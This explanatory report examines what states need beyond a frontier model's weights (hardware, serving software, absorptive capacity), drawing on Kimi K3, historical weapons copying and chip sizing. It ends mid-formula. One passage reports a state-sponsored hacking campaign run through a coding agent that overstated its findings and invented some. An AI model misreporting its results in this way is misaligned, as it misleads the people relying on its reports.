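# What a state needs, besides the model itself, to make use of a frontier AI model

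## What a state has when it has a model's weights

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at a given date. Such models write software, analyse documents, look for weaknesses in computer networks and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few firms in the United States and China produce the strongest models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), and every other state that wants one has to get it from elsewhere. A model cannot run without chips, electricity and software, and it is of little use to a government until officials can access it, trust it and lawfully act on its output.

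### Weights, training and inference

The model itself is a file of numbers called weights. A neural network turns one text into another through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The network handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It computes how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

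A developer produces a model's weights through training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, measures how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The weights stay fixed after training ends, and running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. The data, the research staff and most of the money are needed for training. To run inference, a state needs the weights file, a description of the network's structure (its architecture) and suitable hardware.

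The developer pays to train a model once, and anyone who later holds the weights pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a study of how developers could protect their weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Both models are long obsolete, and by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate the most advanced models cost 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as the year before, but training is still a one-time cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, argues for guarding the weights first because they are the end product of all the expensive steps.

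### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, is a good example because Moonshot published so much of it. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the network has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and can take in about a million tokens at once. The weights came out on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

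K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary ("dense") network, every weight is used in the calculation for every token. All but one of K3's layers instead contain 896 small sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores all 896 for each token and sends the token to the top sixteen, and two more experts process every token. Despite the name, an expert is a stack of weight matrices that nobody trains separately as a specialist, and expert number 1 in one layer has nothing to do with expert number 1 in the next, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights, under 4 percent, are used for any given token.

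Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. The router selects experts afresh in each layer and for each token, so the next token may need experts that the last one didn't use. All 82,432 experts (896 in each of 92 layers) therefore have to be held in the memory of the accelerators, the chips built for AI computation. A state that buys memory for only the "104 billion activated" weights listed on the model card will have far too little.

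Moonshot released a 47-page technical report and code along with K3's weights. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six code repositories under permissive licences. They include the low-level programs that run K3's unusual attention calculation quickly on the chips, and the system of isolated virtual machines in which Moonshot trained the model to act as an agent. Two of the six are demonstrations that K3 itself wrote. Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release them, so nobody could rebuild K3 from the package, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out.

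The licence on the weights is stricter than the one on the code. A company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. According to the newsletter Interconnected's reading of the licence, organisations that run K3 internally should still owe nothing. A ministry that runs K3 on its own machines appears not to need an agreement, but a commercial cloud company that ran it on the ministry's behalf probably would.

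### Five routes to a model

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's interface. The weights stay in the developer's data centre, and the customer installs nothing, sends text, gets text back and pays by the token. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives K3's price as $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. The customer learns fairly little about the model this way. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article written when K3 was available only through the interface, estimates that it has 50 billion active weights, less than half the true figure. Access also depends on the developer having enough capacity, and Moonshot paused new sign-ups in the rush after the launch. The developer's government must permit access too, and the US government did not for a time in June 2026.

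When a licensed copy runs in a government data centre, the state controls the premises where the hardware sits, but the contract determines nearly everything else, including whether the state holds the weights in any meaningful sense. Most uses of a model do not require reading out the full weights, as RAND notes, so a developer can install it behind an interface that resists copying. The state then cannot move the model to another building.

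A state that downloads an open-weight model has its own copy of the weights, which the developer cannot remove from the state's machines. Downloading is the cheapest way to achieve what policy writers call sovereign inference, which means running a model on infrastructure the state controls, whoever trained it. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that small and middle powers can control inference, deployment and data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

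Imitation, or distillation, means training one's own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The state ends up with its own weights and with staff who know how they made them. It needs a training budget and access to the stronger model by one of the other routes. The copy may also be uneven in its abilities. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) raises the suspicion that K3 is partly an imitation, because its skills in hacking and mathematics trail its general scores. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, K3 achieved the most serious kind of software exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. This is thin evidence of distillation, since a model would show the same pattern if its developer had put less training effort into those two subjects. Sellers try to prevent distillation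 by contract. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the outputs to train a competing system.

A state that obtains a model by theft gets the weights file and whatever else the thief took. A gift from a friendly government resembles one of the first three routes, depending on whether that government hands over the file or only lets the state use the model.

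| | Developer's interface | Licensed copy | Open-weight download | Imitation | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, perhaps locked | Yes | Yes, of a different and usually weaker model | Yes |
| Serving software | Runs at the developer's end | Developer supplies it | Public, for prominent models | Public or home-made | Only if the thief took it too |
| Harness | Developer's own, or any compatible one | Depends on the contract | Developer recommends one | State adapts or builds one | Only if the thief took it too |
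| Documentation | User guides | User and operator guides | Model card, often a technical report | State's own records | Whatever the thief found |
| Training data and methods | No | Rarely | Some methods, seldom the data | Yes, the state's own | Little, from the weights alone |
| Updates | Automatic, wanted or not | Depends on the contract | If the developer publishes again | Another round of training | Another theft |
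| Developer's engineers | Behind the service | Depends on the contract | No obligation to help | No | No |
| Legal permission | Yes, revocable | Yes, within the contract | Yes, within the licence | Often contrary to the seller's terms | No |

In the table, "serving software" means the programs that load the weights onto accelerators and handle many users' requests at once. A "harness" is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, files and instructions, so that it can work as an agent as well as answer questions. A model's performance can depend heavily on its harness. Moonshot warns that if K3's harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, the quality of its output "may become highly unstable". But a compatible harness doesn't have to come from the model's developer. On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's harness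 and 67.3 with an independent one.

The row on training data and methods matters even to a state that only wants to use a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that the techniques behind AI progress are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and never fully write down. The weights reveal a few of these techniques, but Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects a thief to learn little about research from the file alone. Better techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If progress continues at that rate, a state that has the weights but none of the know-how will soon have an outdated model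 and no way to improve it.

### Complementary capacity

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to draft decisions on claims. Its accelerators can produce 10,000 drafts a day, and its records system can supply the files for 2,000 claims a day. The law requires an official to check and sign every decision. The office has forty officials who can each handle fifteen a day, so it issues 600 decisions a day. Doubling the accelerators would allow 20,000 drafts a day, but the office would still issue 600 decisions. Doubling the number of officials would raise that to 1,200. Doubling it again would let them sign 2,400, but the office could issue only 2,000 because of the limit on its records system.

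Economists write this as a production function with fixed proportions, in which output equals the smallest of the terms:

output = min(drafts, files, signatures)

Complementary capacity is anything a state needs for the model to be of much use, including chips, engineers, data, trained users and legal authority. This overstates the case somewhat, because these inputs can partly replace one another. A better model may write drafts that an official can check in half the time, and parliament may decide that small claims need no signature. It is still a good guide to what the office should buy next. An office that measures its progress by the number of accelerators it owns will buy the wrong thing.

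A state that has obtained a model meets these requirements in roughly the following order.

1. Run the model. This takes accelerators with enough memory, electricity and serving software.
2. Run it well, at a speed and cost near the developer's own. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide to running an earlier Kimi model on a shared computing cluster, gives an idea of the proportions. The basic installation is the fifth of its fourteen headings, and the next six are all about tuning.
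3. Test it, to learn what this copy can do in the state's own languages and on its own tasks, and whether anyone has tampered with it.
4. Connect it to work, which means real records, real software and a harness that suits both.
5. Govern it. Someone has to decide who may use the model and for what, and someone has to answer for its mistakes.
6. Spread it from the first enthusiasts to ordinary use across an administration, an army or an economy, a process known as diffusion.
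7. Keep it current. K3 already has a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the developers of the open-source serving software vLLM supported it from the day it came out.

The steps don't have to follow a strict order. A sensible government drafts the rules while the engineers are still installing the machines, and it returns to the first step after the last.

### Are the weights the capability?

One view is that whoever has the weights effectively has the capability. According to RAND, attackers who have the weights need only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to abuse the model without restriction, and they might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. K3's first days support this view. On the day of release, vLLM's developers published working software for it, and Willison found seven companies already selling K3 through a single marketplace. A day later,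 the cloud firm Hyperstack was running it for $64 an hour on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which the official instructions did not list. The model was live eleven minutes after the software started, and it held a conversation, used two tools and read an image. If one company can do that in a day, engineering looks like a modest obstacle for a state.

The other side replies that the weights are the easy part, and cites the same week as evidence. The software was ready because Moonshot had worked with outside engineers before the release and given them code. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a redesign of how the software stores and reuses earlier work, a new program for assembling prompts, and a small companion model that raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. Someone who stole an unpublished model of equally novel design would not have this help. Hyperstack's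 test is also weaker evidence than it seems. It was a single run by a firm that rents out the chips in question, and it showed that the model answers but not that it can serve a ministry with thousands of staff. The software also does nothing about the signatures in the benefits office.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the state wants the model for. RAND was considering an attacker, who may need very little besides the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, discovered in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an American company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, the other tools were mostly open-source, and the group never had the weights. People still had to check the results, because the model overstated its findings and invented some. For this kind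 of work, a model and a small skilled team are nearly all a state needs, whereas a tax authority that wants to make a million sound decisions a year needs all seven steps.

It is still disputed how much of the missing capacity a model can supply for itself. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work optimising low-level chip software late in the model's development, which is the kind of scarce engineering that the second side counts as a barrier. If models routinely do this work, the first two steps will become easier for anyone who has a good model. The benefits office would gain much less, because its obstacle is a signature that the law requires.

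## What earlier acquisitions of foreign technology show

Governments have often acquired technology they couldn't have developed themselves, and their experience is useful evidence on whether having a technology is enough to be able to use it. The results vary widely. The Soviet Union copied an American bomber in about two years. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design but never enriched any uranium. China stole design data for American stealth fighters but still spent two decades trying to build a good enough engine.

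### The Soviet copy of the B-29

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet Union had three of them when the war ended. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of its time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on a comparable aircraft, but Stalin told him to drop it and copy the B-29 as quickly as possible.

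Tupolev's engineers took one of the three B-29s apart. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings, according to CBS News. Warfare History Network gives 105,000 as the number of drawings, so one of the two accounts probably confuses parts with drawings. Thousands of people at 900 factories and research institutes worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, seven days a week, and those who failed risked exile to Siberia. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, and more than 270 were in service by 1950.

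The measurements showed Soviet factories what to make but not how to make it. Soviet industry had to produce alloys it had never made before. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, and metric mills didn't roll sheet 1.5875 millimetres (a sixteenth of an inch) thick, so engineers had to convert the dimensions throughout. Instead of copying the gun turrets, they redesigned them to take a Soviet cannon with a longer range and a heavier shell. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* explains that the engines were also Soviet designs, with cylinders like those of an American engine that Soviet factories already built under licence. The Soviet Union therefore needed very little from the captured aircraft to build the engines, which were among the hardest components to make.

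The copying also modernised the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from the design bureaus to the smallest parts suppliers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine considers this more important than anything the Tu-4 did in combat. The bomber itself was soon outdated. By 1951 jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea, while Soviet factories were still building copies of them.

### Absorptive capacity

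Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave economists a name for what Soviet industry had. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and the firm acquires that knowledge largely by doing research of its own. In a simplified form of a model that they had published a year earlier:

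new knowledge = own research + γ × outside knowledge

A firm's absorptive capacity, γ (gamma), is the fraction of outside knowledge it can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. Suppose 100 units of useful knowledge are available outside. A firm that does 20 units of research and has a γ of 0.5 gains 70 units in all, 20 from its own work and 50 from outside. A firm that does 2 units and has a γ of 0.05 gains 7. If spies double the outside knowledge to 200 units, the first firm gains another 50 units and the second another 5. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why espionage is most useful to those who could almost have done the work themselves.

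Cohen and Levinthal warn that in a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may lose the ability to see which new developments matter, and may then never re-enter the field.

The idea of absorptive capacity comes from research on companies. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) apply it to states that copy weapons. For these states, they write, it consists of laboratories, test facilities, factories, skilled workers, and the knowledge retained from earlier projects.

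### Libya's centrifuges and tacit knowledge

Libya is close to the case where γ is zero. In the late 1990s it began buying gas centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. These fast-spinning cylinders separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb from the more common one. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands in cascades. Libya received twenty assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for about two hundred more, and it ordered 10,000 of a better type. By early 2002 it also had documents describing a nuclear weapon.

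Libya acquired nuclear equipment and a weapon design from abroad but had hardly anyone who could use them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), traces the failure to the weakness of the Libyan state. Muammar Gaddafi had severely weakened the institutions needed to plan, staff and supervise a nuclear programme, and the country had few trained scientists and engineers. A uranium conversion plant that arrived in modules in 1986 sat in storage for about a decade. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had got no further than small test cascades of centrifuges, and its officials told international inspectors that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the weapon design.

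Libya stopped under diplomatic pressure and after a shipment of parts was intercepted, so we can't know what it would have achieved with another ten years. Pakistan is a useful comparison because it started from the same family of centrifuge designs. Khan had stolen them in the Netherlands in the 1970s, but he had also worked there with the people who used them, and Pakistan had engineers to work under him. It was producing weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s.

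*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, suggests why documents alone may be of so little use. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories, who said that their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer programs predicted how a design would behave but simplified the physics. Designers gained the tacit knowledge of when to trust the programs through years of tests alongside older colleagues.

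The dates of the first nuclear tests fit this account fairly well. The United States needed about three years with nobody to copy. The Soviet Union, which had detailed descriptions from its spies, took four, and Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, took nearly six. If the written knowledge had been the hard part, the later programmes should have been much quicker. But much of the time went on producing uranium and plutonium, so we can't infer from these dates how much the designers' judgement mattered. Capable people can also evidently rebuild a good deal of tacit knowledge themselves, given time. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no secret documents to design a bomb, and in about three years they produced a credible design on paper.

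A country can also lose tacit knowledge. When the United States tried to remake a warhead material code-named Fogbank, nearly all the staff who had produced it in the 1980s had retired or left, and few records remained. Gilli and Gilli report that the effort took ten years and more than $90 million.

### Stolen fighter designs and China's engines

People most often compare the theft of a model with the theft of American fighter designs. In a 2024 talk on protecting model weights, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how China stole many of the plans for the F-35. The United States had spent over $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. Ladish showed the F-35 beside the "copycat fighter" that followed, a comparison that suggests theft gave China most of what it needed.

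Gilli and Gilli describe a much slower process in China, despite its unusually extensive access to foreign technology. Hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took some fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. China also had the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and help from former employees of Western aerospace firms and from Russian experts who taught its workers to assemble Russian fighters. China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. The J-20 entered service in 2017, and by Gilli and Gilli's account it was still inferior to the American F-22, which had been in service since 2005.

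The engine was the worst problem. The early J-20s flew with Russian engines that were too weak for sustained supersonic flight without afterburners. The older Chinese engines that replaced them had the same weakness. The engine China wanted for the aircraft exploded in a ground test in 2015, and at the 2018 Zhuhai airshow, three of the four J-20s on display were flying with Russian engines again. By then, China had spent about $22 billion developing its own fighter engine. The J-11, an earlier fighter copied from a Russian design, reportedly needed an engine overhaul every thirty hours of flight at one stage, compared with every four hundred for the Russian original.

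This may have taken so much longer than the Tu-4 because weapons have become more complex. Gilli and Gilli argue that the increase is so great that copying a weapon is now nearly as hard as inventing it. They put the number of components in a combat aircraft at tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. More parts create more possible clashes between them, since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and tripling the number of parts gives about nine times as many pairs.

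Part counts can't be the whole explanation, though. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts, according to CBS News, and a modern fighter has fewer than three times as many. Precision and software seem to be better measures of the difference. A tenth of a millimetre can matter in a modern jet engine, and three screws that stick out slightly can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software and the F-22 has 1.7 million. The Soviet Union also had a suitable engine almost ready, unlike China. China couldn't draw the skill from its other industries either, as countries did in the First World War when carmakers built aircraft engines. Western makers of military engines rely on a huge supply chain that the airline business pays for, and China hardly has a civil engine industry, as The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* points out.

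Copying didn't save much money either. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, a saving of 16 to 30 percent. (They put it at 14 to 20 percent, which doesn't follow from the prices they quote.) They also note that although the US Air Force owned every drawing of the F-22, it learned in 2017 that restarting the production line, which had closed in 2011, would cost $10 billion.

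Their forecast has proved less accurate than their history. In 2019 they quoted a source who saw "no fundamental solution" to the engine problem. A J-20 with Chinese engines appeared at Zhuhai in 2021, and Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, quotes a Chinese commentator who credits those engines with sustained supersonic cruise. Li writes for a state newspaper, so the performance claim deserves some skepticism. The growth in production is harder to dismiss. The upgraded J-20A flew in rehearsals for this year's show on 4 December, and Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, describes a fleet growing at an impressive pace. China did succeed, but it took more than twenty years, and it had to learn to make engines to do so.

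A good aircraft is only part of a stealth capability. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute describes American stealth as a combination of engineering, mission planning and operational expertise. Its analysts think Chinese military writers give the hardware too much credit, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). The US Air Force has reasons to favour that conclusion, but the conclusion fits a wider finding. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* reports that scholars of military change generally agree that weapons spread more easily than the doctrines and organisations needed to use them.

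### Objections to Gilli and Gilli

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts the argument for stealth fighters but doubts that it extends much further. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that many industrial countries could acquire cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons. Whether they do depends mostly on whether they choose to spend the money, which Farley calls "discretionary" diffusion. He also thinks that the article he is responding to neglects the legal arms trade. Willing cooperation between a seller's engineers and a buyer's may transfer far more than hacking does. The early history of the jet engine supports this. According to *Powering Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Britain gave its technology to the United States as a partner, and the Soviet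 Union captured Germany's.

Gilli and Gilli contrast China's difficulties with the ease with which imperial Germany matched HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, within three to five years. Farley also objects to this comparison, arguing that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research, so we would expect the battleship to be easier to copy in any period. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answer that the F-22 also rearranged improved older technologies, and that the Dreadnought's turbines and fire control were very new at the time. They add that the growth in complexity over a century outweighs this distinction anyway. Their answer is reasonable, but the comparison still rests on two cases that differ in many ways.

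Some of the evidence is also disputed. Gilli and Gilli treat the J-20's canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor stealth design. Aviation Week calls such criticism largely unfounded because American firms also drew up stealthy designs with canards, though it still rates the J-20 as easier to detect than the F-35, particularly from behind. Copying may also have worked quickly in some cases. China made its nuclear submarines quieter in roughly half the time it took the United States and the Soviet Union, and CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* raises espionage as a possible reason.

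Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, an exchange of replies in the journal that had published the original article. Michael Horowitz also proposed a rival theory, in which the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires.

These objections mostly limit the argument to the hardest technologies and do not refute the importance of absorptive capacity. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology. Cohen and Levinthal's formula would suggest this result, because the same stolen files are worth more when absorptive capacity (γ) rises.

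### Weights compared with blueprints

Copying a weights file costs almost nothing and requires no factory. Soviet metallurgists had to approximate American alloys, but a copied file is identical to the original. An engineer can confirm this in minutes by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does. For a well-known open-weight model, free public serving software also provides much of the know-how needed to run it, which is how Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering questions a day after its release.

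It is therefore misleading to call weights a blueprint, because they are the finished product. Nearly every difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe lies in turning instructions for an aircraft into a working machine. Stealing weights is more like capturing a B-29 along with a device that duplicates it for the price of a hard disk. The comparison with stolen fighter designs understates what a thief can do with a model this year.

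The fighter case is a much better guide to making the next model. The blueprint corresponds to the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments, and the engine designers correspond to a research staff that has trained large models before. Engineers can learn less about these from a model's weights than they could learn about American manufacturing from the B-29, because they can see how a wing was riveted by taking it apart, but nobody can work out the data and training decisions behind a model by examining its 2.8 trillion weights.

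A state learns less from a technology that is easy to copy. Soviet industry learned to build modern aircraft because it had to remake 105,000 parts. A ministry that downloads a model and runs it with public software learns very little, and its γ barely changes. It will be no better able to judge or adapt the next model unless its engineers do harder work on this one, such as retraining it on the national language or moving it to a different kind of chip.

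Accelerator chips are the closest parallel to jet engines. A state can copy a model's weights as often as it likes but not the chips, and very few companies make good ones. China flew the J-20 on Russian engines for years because Russia was willing to sell them. A state without a chip industry depends on its suppliers in the same way, though it can also rent chips by the hour from someone who already has them.

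The value of a second-best copy depends on whether an opponent is working against it. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis argue that coming second in stealth may mean comparatively little, because an enemy's radar is searching for the smallest flaw. The same holds for an intelligence service using a model to break into networks defended by a stronger one. The benefits office described earlier has no such opponent, so if its model is six months behind the best, its drafts will be slightly worse but claimants will still get their decisions.

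Unlike the technologies in the earlier cases, a model can answer questions about its own installation, write software for unfamiliar chips and teach the staff. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence could only complement human intuition in weapons development. That now looks too cautious, at least for software, given how much of its own low-level chip code K3 has written. A good model may therefore raise its holder's absorptive capacity, which no aircraft or centrifuge did by itself. It can't remove Libya's problem altogether, because someone still has to notice when the advice is wrong. A state with nobody competent to evaluate a weapon design would probably also struggle to evaluate a model's explanation of why its servers keep failing.

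### Tests for an acquired model

The cases suggest some questions to ask about a state that says it has a frontier model.

1. How long does it run between failures? The J-11's engines worked, thirty hours at a time. A demonstration to visiting journalists proves about as much as a single flight, so an analyst should look for months of service under a real load.
2. Can the state's own staff rebuild the installation on empty machines, with no help from the supplier? If foreign engineers did the work and have since gone home, the first serious fault will give the answer.
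3. Who is able to judge the model's output? Libya's officials could read the weapon documents and had no way of telling whether the design would work. A good sign is a record of errors that the government's own people found before the supplier or the press did.
4. Which components does the state still have to buy, and who could stop the sale? For most states the list will start with accelerators.
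5. What has the state changed? The Tu-4 had Soviet guns and Soviet engines, which showed that its builders understood the aircraft well enough to alter it. An untouched copy of the developer's recommended installation shows only that someone followed the instructions.
6. How long did the second model take? Outside help can account for all of a first success. If the same staff install the successor in a fraction of the time, they have learned something from the first.

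## Working out the chips, memory and electricity needed

The chips a state buys must have enough combined memory to hold the whole model and produce tokens fast enough for everyone using it at the busiest time of day. Eight suitable chips can hold Kimi K3, but a government with 100,000 officials would probably want about 2,000 chips.

### Memory

Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits for each weight plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 weights. That comes to 4.25 bits, or 0.53 bytes, per weight. The chipmaker AMD (2026) has published the model's dimensions, which let us check the size of the file. Each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, and there are 896 experts in each of 92 layers:

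92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights

2.72 trillion × 0.53 bytes ≈ 1,446 GB

The remaining 57 billion or so weights take two bytes each, which adds 114 GB and brings the total to about 1,561 GB. A buyer using the usual shortcut of half a byte per weight would get 1,400 GB and might conclude that eight chips with 192 GB each (1,536 GB in all) are enough, when they are about 25 GB short.

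| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy of K3 | Total memory | Left after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB | 1,511 GB |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |

Twenty H100s would have enough total memory, but the usual way of dividing a model gives every chip an equal slice of each layer. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) explains that the number of chips must therefore divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do, and sixteen H100s have too little memory, so this method requires 32. The H200 row is based on a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, which describes a working installation with 102.75 GB of weights on each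 chip. According to the cloud firm Spheron, the successor model K3.1 Pro has a file of the same size, so the same calculations apply to it.

The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. It keeps intermediate results for each token it has already read, because recomputing them for every new token would be far too slow. K3 limits this memory by storing something for every token in only 24 of its 93 layers (576 numbers per layer), while the other 69 keep a record of fixed size however long the conversation gets. At one byte per number, a session of a million tokens takes 14.5 GB. In AMD's arrangement, each of the eight chips holds its own copy of this data along with 205 GB of weights, which leaves room for at most five such sessions. AMD capped its own test at 64 sessions of 16,384 tokens, or about a million tokens in total.

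Hyperstack's installation on 32 H100s, for example, ran short of this memory. Its software advertised a limit of a million tokens per conversation. After loading the weights and reserving space for other purposes, it had room for only 140,352 tokens in total, shared by up to 49 requests. If all 49 came at once, each would get fewer than 3,000 tokens, or about four pages of text. Anyone inspecting such a system should ask for the total session memory, because the advertised conversation length is a poor guide to how many people can use it.

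K3 fits on eight accelerators, but Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more, joined by very fast links, because, as Hyperstack reports, inference is more efficient when more chips can exchange data at high speed. Spheron dismisses the advice as "a footnote" and not a plan for sizing a cluster. Both positions make sense, because the extra accelerators improve efficiency but aren't needed to fit the model.

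The efficiency comes from how much work a chip does each time it reads its memory. To produce one more token for each user, it must read all the weights that any of those users' tokens need. With 64 tokens in progress, each expert receives an average of 64 × 16 ÷ 896, or about 1.1 tokens, so the chip reads a large matrix to do very little work. With 4,096 tokens in progress, each expert receives about 73 for the same amount of reading. A large group of chips can hold enough conversations to keep that many tokens in progress, and it also shortens each step. An MI355X reads at most 8 terabytes a second, so reading 205 GB takes about 26 milliseconds, which limits each user to roughly 39 tokens a second unless the software guesses several tokens ahead. When the experts are spread over 64 chips, each chip holds only about 23 GB of them, which it can read in 3 milliseconds.

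### Throughput

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a continuous benchmark of how fast different chips run different models. Its engineers increase the number of simultaneous users and record both the total output and the speed that each user gets. The more users share a chip, the more tokens it produces and the longer each of them waits. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* and SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* give these results for August 2026:

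| Speed for each user (tokens a second) | B300: tokens a second per chip | GB200: tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | 6,234 |
| 50 | 6,083 | 4,579 |
| 75 | 4,650 | 3,152 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 2,273 |
| 150 | 2,075 | 1,247 |

The B300's peak was 12,566 tokens a second, about twice its output at 50 tokens a second per user. A ministry that wanted that user speed but planned from the peak would buy about half the chips it needed. Output also varies widely between chips at the same user speed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks Nvidia's GB300 first of five, with 8,047 tokens a second, and AMD's MI355X last, with 1,622. The MI355X was running the general-purpose vLLM software. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the chip does much better with AMD's own software, and that at some response times it beats the GB300 on performance per dollar.

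These figures count both input and output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* warns readers to check this before comparing figures. Its formula divides a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens the chip handles in an hour. A B300 costs a large cloud company $2.26 an hour and handles 6,083 tokens a second, or 21.9 million an hour. Dividing the two gives the published price of $0.10 per million "total tokens", which confirms that the 6,083 includes input.

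Almost all of those tokens are input. The benchmark replays 393 recorded sessions of people using a coding agent, and SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* gives the median request as 142,016 tokens in and 444 out. An agent sends the whole history of its work with each new request, and the server reuses most of its earlier results instead of processing the history again. At the median proportions, a B300 that handles 6,083 tokens a second writes only about 19 of them.

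### A service for 100,000 officials

Suppose that 5 percent of the officials, or 5,000 people, are using the model at the busiest moment of the day. Most of them ask questions about documents. Each sends one request a minute, with 8,000 tokens of documents and instructions, and gets 1,000 tokens back. One in ten has instead set an agent to work on a longer task. The number of chips is then:

chips = (requests a second × tokens per request ÷ tokens a second per chip) × peak margin × spares

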